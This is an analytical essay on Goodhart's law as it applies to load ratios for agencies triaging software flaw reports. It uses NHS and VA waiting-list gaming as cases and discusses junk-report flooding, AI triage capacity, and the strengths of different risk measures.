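Goodhart's law is often summarised as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of it after the British government tried to control inflation through targets for the money supply. People who know they will be judged by a figure may change the figure instead of the thing it was supposed to measure.

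*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the real goal differ by an extreme amount. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that these differences are independent of the goal, and still finds a case in which fat-tailed differences, where extreme values are relatively common, lead to over-optimisation. The gap between a load ratio and the actual danger could well be fat-tailed, since one neglected report can cause a disaster. Pressure to lower the ratio might then do more harm than ignoring the ratio.

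In England, for example, the government published star ratings for health service organisations from 2001. The ratings depended heavily on waiting times, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. One target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected evidence that some hospitals and ambulance services had met their targets by means other than improving their service. A team that handles reports of software flaws could use similar methods.

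| What some hospitals and ambulance services did | What a software team could do |
|---|---|
| Kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours | Leave reports in an inbox and record them as received only when someone is free |
| Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds | Move waiting reports to a category outside the backlog |
| Brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while inspectors measured waiting times | Estimate capacity in a week when all other work has stopped |
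| "Corrected" ambulance response times to below eight minutes | Change the dates on which reports arrived |
| Delayed follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover | Neglect checks on whether earlier fixes worked |

One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood leave open the possibility that some of the improvements were real. Official figures for 2004/05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits probably got shorter, though by less than the official figures suggested. Nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being assessed.

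Staff can also keep people out of the official queue. At the veterans' hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, inspectors found about 1,400 veterans on the official list for a primary care appointment and over 3,500 more who were waiting but not on it. A load ratio calculated from the official list would have missed about 70% of the people waiting. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), 30 of the 79 employees interviewed said they had entered the wrong date for when a patient wanted care, which made the wait appear to be zero days. The inspectors found 28 patients with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died, but could not establish that the delays had caused the deaths.

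Comparing the recorded backlog with arrivals and completed work can expose some of this manipulation. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, applied this check to England's waiting list for planned hospital care. In May 2025 hospitals reported completing 86 cases for every 100 new referrals, yet the list shrank. Over the previous two financial years, about 245,000 cases a month had left the list without being counted as completed.

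That gap does not prove that anyone cheated. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) explains that hospitals often discover completed cases too late to include them in the monthly figures. Unreported removals also fell from an average of 17% of all removals before the pandemic to 14% since 2021. Among unreported removals with a recorded reason in 2025, 49% of patients had started treatment, almost the same as the 50% among reported completions. But hospitals recorded a reason for only a small subset, and 11% of the patients in it had missed their first appointment, compared with 1% of reported completions.

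The check is therefore good at finding missing cases but cannot explain them. To explain them, auditors would have to examine a random sample of individual records. Re-checking decisions would reveal any drop in standards, and auditors could send in test reports to find out whether an agency discourages or ignores reports. These defences would probably limit gaming, especially if the figure only informed decisions. Gaming would be harder to prevent if an AI developer could not release a model until maintainers' load fell below a set level, because the developer would want a low figure and overworked maintainers might benefit from a high one.

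### Attackers who fill the queue

People outside an organisation can also distort its load ratio. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure "adversarial Goodhart", one of the four ways a measure can go wrong in their classification. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 hours a week to examine flaw reports and receives 700 hours of genuine work. An attacker uses AI to send another 800 plausible but worthless reports that each take half an hour to reject. The load ratio rises from 0.70 to 1.10 without any increase in the number of real flaws.

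The higher ratio reflects a real problem, because genuine reports now wait longer. 1.10 is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to call in more staff or filter the reports. But the ratio would be a bad automatic trigger for rules that affect other people. If a regulator delayed new AI models whenever the ratio passed 0.90, a company could delay a rival's model by flooding the agency with junk reports.

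Agencies can limit reports from new senders, require a working demonstration of the flaw, or charge a deposit that they return for honest reports. Each of these makes flooding harder but may also deter people who have found real flaws. When curl stopped paying for reports, it removed a reason to send false ones, but also a reward for careful research.

An agency could also publish two ratios, 1.10 for all work and 0.70 for reports that proved genuine. This largely solves the problem for rules about AI releases, which could use the second figure. But the second figure would be delayed, because reports must be examined to find out which are genuine, and an overloaded agency takes longer to do that.

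### Capacity when AI takes over triage

Warning levels assume that capacity stays roughly the same, but AI tools can change it within weeks. Suppose the agency receives 80 easy reports a week that take two hours each and 20 hard ones that take 27 hours each, which adds up to 700 hours of work. If an AI tool takes over the easy ones, it handles 80% of the reports but saves only 160 hours, or 23% of the work.

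Before it had the AI tool, the agency could handle about 143 reports a week with 1,000 hours of analysts' time and this mix of easy and hard cases. With the tool it can handle 185. If managers respond by cutting analysts' time to 600 hours, the limit drops to 111. A warning level of 140 reports a week would have been sensible at first, too cautious once the tool was in use, and dangerously high after the cut in hours.

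The cuts also create a new weakness. The load ratio is 0.90 while the AI tool works, but if the tool fails, analysts have to take back the easy reports and the ratio rises to 1.17. Many agencies might use the same AI provider, so an outage could overload all of them on the same day. *R-BED* requires at least one stress scenario for any AI system with authority to act at scale, and lists the failure of a shared component among the events to consider.

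Agencies could update their warning levels after every major change in tools and express them in hours of work instead of numbers of reports. This works for the load on human analysts, though it requires repeated tests. It works less well for the AI's share, because software can close almost any number of reports if mistakes are tolerated. If 1% of the reports that the tool closes describe real flaws, the agency will wrongly dismiss about 42 flaws a year, and none of them will appear in its backlog. As AI does more of the triage, the load ratio therefore becomes less informative and the agency has more need to know the AI's error rate.

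### Four measures compared

Capability tests avoid some of these problems because they can take place before a model's release. They measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in real software. But Murray and colleagues point out that capabilities are only the source of the risk, and that tests often miss factors such as how attackers behave and whom they target. Counts of confirmed harm are also useful. For example, the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years helps set an upper limit on the current risk, although a new technology could change that risk.

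The table compares these two measures with event counts and overload measures. The entries are judgements of how useful each measure is, assuming someone collects the data competently.

| Danger | Event counts | Confirmed-harm counts | Capability tests | Overload measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small harms | Useful if reporting rules stay the same | Best of the four, but often late | Weak, because they don't show how often people misuse a model | Useful if each harm creates work for someone |
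| Sudden surges | Show the rise but not whether responders can cope | Usually too late | Can give warning before a model's release | Best of the four, if capacity figures are up to date |
| Hidden harm | Miss it | Miss it until someone investigates | Can show that it is possible, not that it is happening | Miss it, and may improve when people stop looking |
| Rare catastrophe | Weak, because common events reveal little about extreme ones | Weak, though a long record without attacks can limit estimates | Best of the four, but don't give a probability | Useful only in stress tests |
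| Slow erosion of a service | Can stay flat while staff leave | Usually too late | Little use | Best of the four, if someone also tracks errors and people who give up |
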